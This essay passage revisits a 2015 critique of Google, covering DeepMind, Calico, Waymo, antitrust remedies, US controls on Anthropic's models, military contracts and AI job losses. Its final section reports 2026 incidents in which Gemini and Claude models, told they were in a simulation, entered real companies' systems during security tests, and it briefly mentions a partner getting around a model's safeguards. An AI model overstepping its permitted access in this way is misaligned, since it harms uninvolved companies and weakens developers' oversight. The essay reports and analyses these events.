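DeepMind wanted to build programs that could learn almost anything, and it kept working on games after Google bought it. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go has too many positions for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched mainly the lines of play that these networks rated highly. It had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. A 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

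This made DeepMind famous, but it lost about £470 million in 2018. In 2020 it reported its first profit, £44 million, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what Alphabet chose to pay its own laboratory. The analysts who doubted in 2014 that anyone could trace a profit to AI were right for years.

AlphaFold was useful to people outside Google. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and scientists could spend years determining a single shape in the laboratory. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It compares the chain with related chains in other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network trained on known structures uses these comparisons to predict where the atoms are, and estimates how reliable each part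 of the prediction is.

In a blind test in 2020, the second version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. By 2022 DeepMind and its European partner institute had published more than 200 million predicted structures for free. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker, an American biochemist, for designing new proteins.

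Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the group that grew out of the YouTube experiment, in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google was hurrying to catch up. The merged laboratory released its first Gemini models that December. Gemini 4 is now among the strongest models available to the public, along with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of Google's business now depends on DeepMind, which it originally bought for research.

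### Calico

Calico has had plenty of time and money. After their original 2014 agreement, Calico and AbbVie each committed another $500 million in 2018 and again in 2021. These commitments don't show how much the companies actually spent. Under the 2021 extension, Calico would do research until 2025 and take drugs through early trials until 2030, and AbbVie could take over afterwards.

Some of the research did address ageing itself. In 2018 Calico scientists examined records of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats, small African rodents that can live for over 30 years. The risk of dying rises steeply with age in most mammals, including people, but it did not in the mole-rats, even long past the age at which a rodent of that size would be expected to die. In another study, Calico scientists used family trees covering hundreds of millions of people and concluded that genes account for well under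 10% of the differences in human lifespan, which was discouraging for anyone hoping to find a few genes for long life. Earlier estimates had been too high partly because people tend to marry partners whose families live about as long as their own.

The drug candidates targeted particular diseases. Fosigotifator, the best known, was meant to help nerve cells resume making proteins after stress. Calico and AbbVie tested it against ALS, a fatal disease in which patients gradually lose control of their muscles. In January 2025 the trial's organisers announced that it had not slowed the disease over 24 weeks on the main measure, which combined physical function and survival. The partners also tested drugs in early cancer trials. In 2025 Calico licensed from the Chinese company Mabwell an antibody against interleukin-11, a signalling protein linked to ageing in mice.

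No trial has shown that a Calico drug lengthens human life, and no one has shown that any drug can make healthy people live longer by slowing ageing. Blood pressure treatment and giving up smoking do add years to people's lives, but they do so by preventing disease. Ten years is not very long in drug development, and one failed candidate doesn't prove that the whole approach is wrong, but Calico is still very far from achieving Jansen's decades of extra life.

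### The car, the glasses and the balloons

Google's car project became a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in December 2016. Sergey Brin had predicted in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2017 volunteers around Phoenix, Arizona, could ride in one, but with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

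In February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and it raised $16 billion from investors who valued it at $126 billion. It is unclear whether Waymo can make money. Alphabet reports its results together with those of its other side ventures, and together they lost $4.4 billion in 2024.

Google relaunched Glass in 2017 as a tool for factories and other workplaces, where workers could see instructions with both hands free. It stopped selling Glass in March 2023 and announced new glasses with eyewear brands two years later. X's Loon project used high-altitude balloons to bring internet access to remote areas. Loon started a commercial service in Kenya in 2020, but Alphabet closed the project in January 2021 because it could not get costs low enough for a lasting business. Nest rejoined Google in 2018 and remains a brand of home devices.

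### Singularity University

Singularity University lost much of its connection with Google. Google had paid for students to attend the main summer course, but Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the company had ended this grant, worth about $1.5 million a year. Bloomberg also reported allegations of sexual assault by a teacher and theft by an executive. Singularity University had by then become a for-profit company, and it later left the NASA site.

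This weakens the idea of a school for a future ruling class, although the school's doctrine did not depend on that idea. Kurzweil stayed at Google and in 2024 published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in which he still predicted the singularity for 2045.

### What a critic in 2015 would have misjudged

The headlines of 2015 made the walking robots, Glass and Calico seem more important than they turned out to be. BigDog looked frightening on video, people wore Glass in public, and Calico prompted talk of abolishing death. Singularity University also proved less influential than it looked. The self-driving car is harder to classify because it also got plenty of attention at the time, but a critic who dismissed it as another Californian fantasy would have been wrong.

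DeepMind was the easiest of the three to underrate. It had almost no income in 2015, but Google could put its work into products people already used, without needing a new kind of device. A critic who treated advanced AI mainly as an ideology would have missed how much of it was going to work.

Alphabet sold or closed Boston Dynamics, Loon and Everyday Robots when it saw no viable business in them. This counts against Jansen's transhumanist explanation and suggests that Google acted for profit rather than from faith. Calico is the strongest evidence for Jansen's explanation, because it received money for years without a product, but drug companies routinely wait that long.

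## Have corporate power, data and automation developed as Wagner warned?

Two American judges have ruled that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and advertising technology, the businesses that paid for its robots and laboratories, so Wagner's starting point was sound. His expectation that decisions would pass from politics to owners and engineers has proved less accurate, because the US government now intervenes quite forcefully in the AI industry.

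### The search and advertising rulings

Most people keep the search engine that comes with their phone or browser, so Google paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make it the default. Vaheesan (2026) reports in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The US Department of Justice described a self-reinforcing cycle in which monopoly profits paid for the deals that kept competitors out. For years Google handled about 90% of American searches. In August 2024, nearly four years after the government sued, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law to maintain its monopoly.

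The advertising case was more about coercion. A news site that sells advertising space needs an ad server to manage the space and an exchange where advertisers bid for it. Google owned AdX, the exchange publishers most needed, and made them use its ad server, DFP, to reach it. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that publishers used DFP because of this tie rather than because they thought it was better.

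The government asked for a breakup in both cases and didn't get one. In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also let Google keep paying for default placement. Brinkema's decision on remedies, which became public on 16 September 2026, left AdX and DFP with Google. It must now connect both to Prebid, a free alternative that anyone can use, and stop favouring itself in the bidding.

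The Department of Justice (2026) called this a significant victory. Vaheesan, whose institute had filed briefs on the government's side, thinks the judges let Google keep the tools it had used to break the law. All three federal attempts to break up big technology companies have failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Google is appealing in both cases. The government has also appealed in the search case and, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others.

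One of Mehta's reasons matters a good deal for Wagner's argument. DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) notes that generative AI played a key role in the decision as a new threat to Google's dominance. Mehta called for humility about intervening in such a fast-changing market. This looks rather like Giddens's answer in London, in that someone in authority cites technology as a reason to hold back. But Mehta was talking about products that people already used instead of Google, not about a predicted Singularity. His order also stops Google from using exclusive contracts to spread its Gemini app. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues optimistically that innovation had disrupted Google's core business before the judge could act, but Vaheesan doubts that the monopoly is so precarious.

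### OpenAI and Anthropic

Wagner's story did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that did most to unsettle Google. OpenAI started in December 2015, and some of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists both alongside Google DeepMind as the American laboratories with a clear lead.

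Google had nearly everything that Wagner's argument treats as a source of power, including money, data and some of the best researchers in the field. In 2017 its own staff published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. But OpenAI reached the public first, which suggests that a monopoly in search doesn't guarantee one in AI.

However, the newcomers needed wealthy investors. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and Google itself owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. That October, Google also agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million of its AI chips. Wagner's criticism therefore applies better to a small group of companies with the money and data centres to train such models than to Google alone.

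### The government and the models

In June 2026 a US government order took two AI models off the market within hours. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the likely legal basis. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using a model over the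 internet counts as an export when the model stays on American servers.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and also appeared with other public models. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

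OpenAI seems to have taken the order as a warning. Two weeks later, at the government's request, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. Yet an executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result licensing in all but name. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published its framework for such models, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered.

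This complicates Wagner's account of a Silicon Valley that expected technology to shrink the state. The state has not shrunk, and the engineers lost a decision they would certainly have preferred to make themselves. Congress did not make it either. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as typical of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion. Citizens and their representatives have little more say when officials decide in secret than when owners do. The government also appears to have relied on a company with a financial stake in Anthropic to tell it what was wrong with the model.

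Congress has been slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House by mid-September. By early December, three proposals that were more ambitious were under discussion. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

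Until one of them passes, much depends on promises. Google and five other companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors of their own choosing by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### The Royal Free records

Google began tracking people for advertising well before it bought DeepMind. Vaheesan, drawing on the media scholar Matthew Crain, dates this to the period after Google went public in 2004, when investors wanted new sources of revenue. Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, partly to extend this tracking across the web.

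DeepMind's work with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, is a better test of Wagner's concern because health records are so sensitive. The two signed an agreement in September 2015 to build Streams, an app that alerted doctors when a patient's blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula and no advanced AI. The Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney injury, to develop and test the app.

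In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law. It had not properly told patients that DeepMind would use their records for testing, or shown that testing required so many. The hospitals had relied on patients' implied consent, which covers sharing records for treatment but not for testing an app. The regulator imposed no fine and let the work continue once the Royal Free promised to correct its procedures. The regulator ruled against the hospitals because they were legally in charge of the data and DeepMind was only processing it for them.

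DeepMind had said it would never link the records to Google accounts or services. In November 2018 Google announced it would take over the Streams team. Critics considered this a broken promise, although nobody has shown that Google used the records for advertising. Google later retired the app. A former patient sued on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024, largely because their circumstances differed too much for one person to represent them all.

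The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation closed some of these gaps when it took effect in May 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. A company that processes data for someone else now has legal duties of its own, so a regulator could act directly against a firm in DeepMind's position. Organisations must assess the risks before they start a project like this one. In Britain, the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million for not explaining its personalised advertising clearly enough and not obtaining valid consent for it.

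The new rules give people rights over their own data, but these fall well short of Wagner's "data democracy". The Royal Free case doesn't fit his idea of self-surrender very well, because nobody had asked the patients, so they did not give up their say.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

In 2017, about four years after stating its reluctance to become a military contractor, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Human analysts reviewed the results and the software did not fire weapons, but better analysis of drone footage can help an army choose targets.

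Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Pichai then published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. For a while, employees with no formal power over the company had largely succeeded in influencing what it built.

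The pledge always allowed other military work. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Employees protested again, with less success. Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over the Israeli contract in April 2024.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. That July the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December the Pentagon made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a service for its roughly three million military and civilian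 staff. The advertised uses included research, formatting documents and analysing video.

Wagner's chapter on military robots looks much more relevant to Google now than it did in 2015. But none of these contracts shows Google building a weapon that selects its own targets, which was his main fear.

Anthropic's experience also complicates Wagner's picture of industry and the military working in parallel. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It would be odd to call the government's position the democratic one merely because voters had chosen the president, or to leave such limits to a supplier's conscience.

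### Layoffs and missing jobs

In his subtitle, Wagner calls humans a model being phased out, and most people would notice that first in their work. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or about 70 million over the same 42 months, so the layoffs attributed to AI would be around 0.3% of the total.

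The count depends on what companies say about themselves, so it could be too high or too low. An executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out any work that AI creates. Goldman estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend.

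A larger number comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in November 2026. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissed them, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the change.

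These missing jobs are the difference between actual employment and a projection that assumes white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. But companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then faced much higher interest rates. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few businesses had reorganised their work around it. The report names AI as a possible cause, and AI may well explain more of the gap in 2026 than in 2023, but we can't tell from the gap alone how much is due to AI and how much to other causes.

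A better test compares workers who face the same conditions apart from AI. In 2025 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues did this with payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for company-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, by contrast, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Danish records up to 2024. The models have improved a great deal since both studies. The evidence suggests that some young people are finding it harder to start their careers, which is serious, but it is far from showing that human workers are being phased out.

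### When models entered real systems

Wagner regarded stories of a machine takeover as a distraction from the people who own the machines. In 2026, several AI models acted in ways that resembled the start of such stories. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents involving its Claude models between late July and early September.

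Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic put the incidents down partly to this mistake, but it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they acted against their developers' intentions. The models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

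This supports Bostrom's point that a machine can do harm without malice, which Wagner dismissed too quickly. Companies that had never agreed to take part bore the consequences, so the danger is no longer just a topic on which like-minded authors quote one another.

The incidents can also support Wagner. On this reading, the problem was the power of the people in charge, who had handed over too much. People built the models, gave them tools for breaking into computers and failed to check where the connection led. No model took control of a company or resisted its developers. The developers also ran the tests, investigated what went wrong and decided much of what the public would learn.

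That reading is fair, but it stretches the idea of self-surrender. The testers made a technical mistake that someone completely opposed to rule by machines could also make. They had not come to believe that the machine was wiser than they were or should decide for them. The incidents don't overturn Wagner's ranking of dangers, since far more people live with the power of large companies than have suffered from a runaway model. But they show that a model's behaviour can itself be a danger, which better politics alone would not remove.

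Later events also count against the idea that fear of the machines distracts people from the companies that own them. In September, that fear led a group of organisations to demand binding rules from the Senate, citing the summer's incidents. In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own safety standards and called for mandatory, independent audits. Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute, which has warned for years about AI escaping human control.
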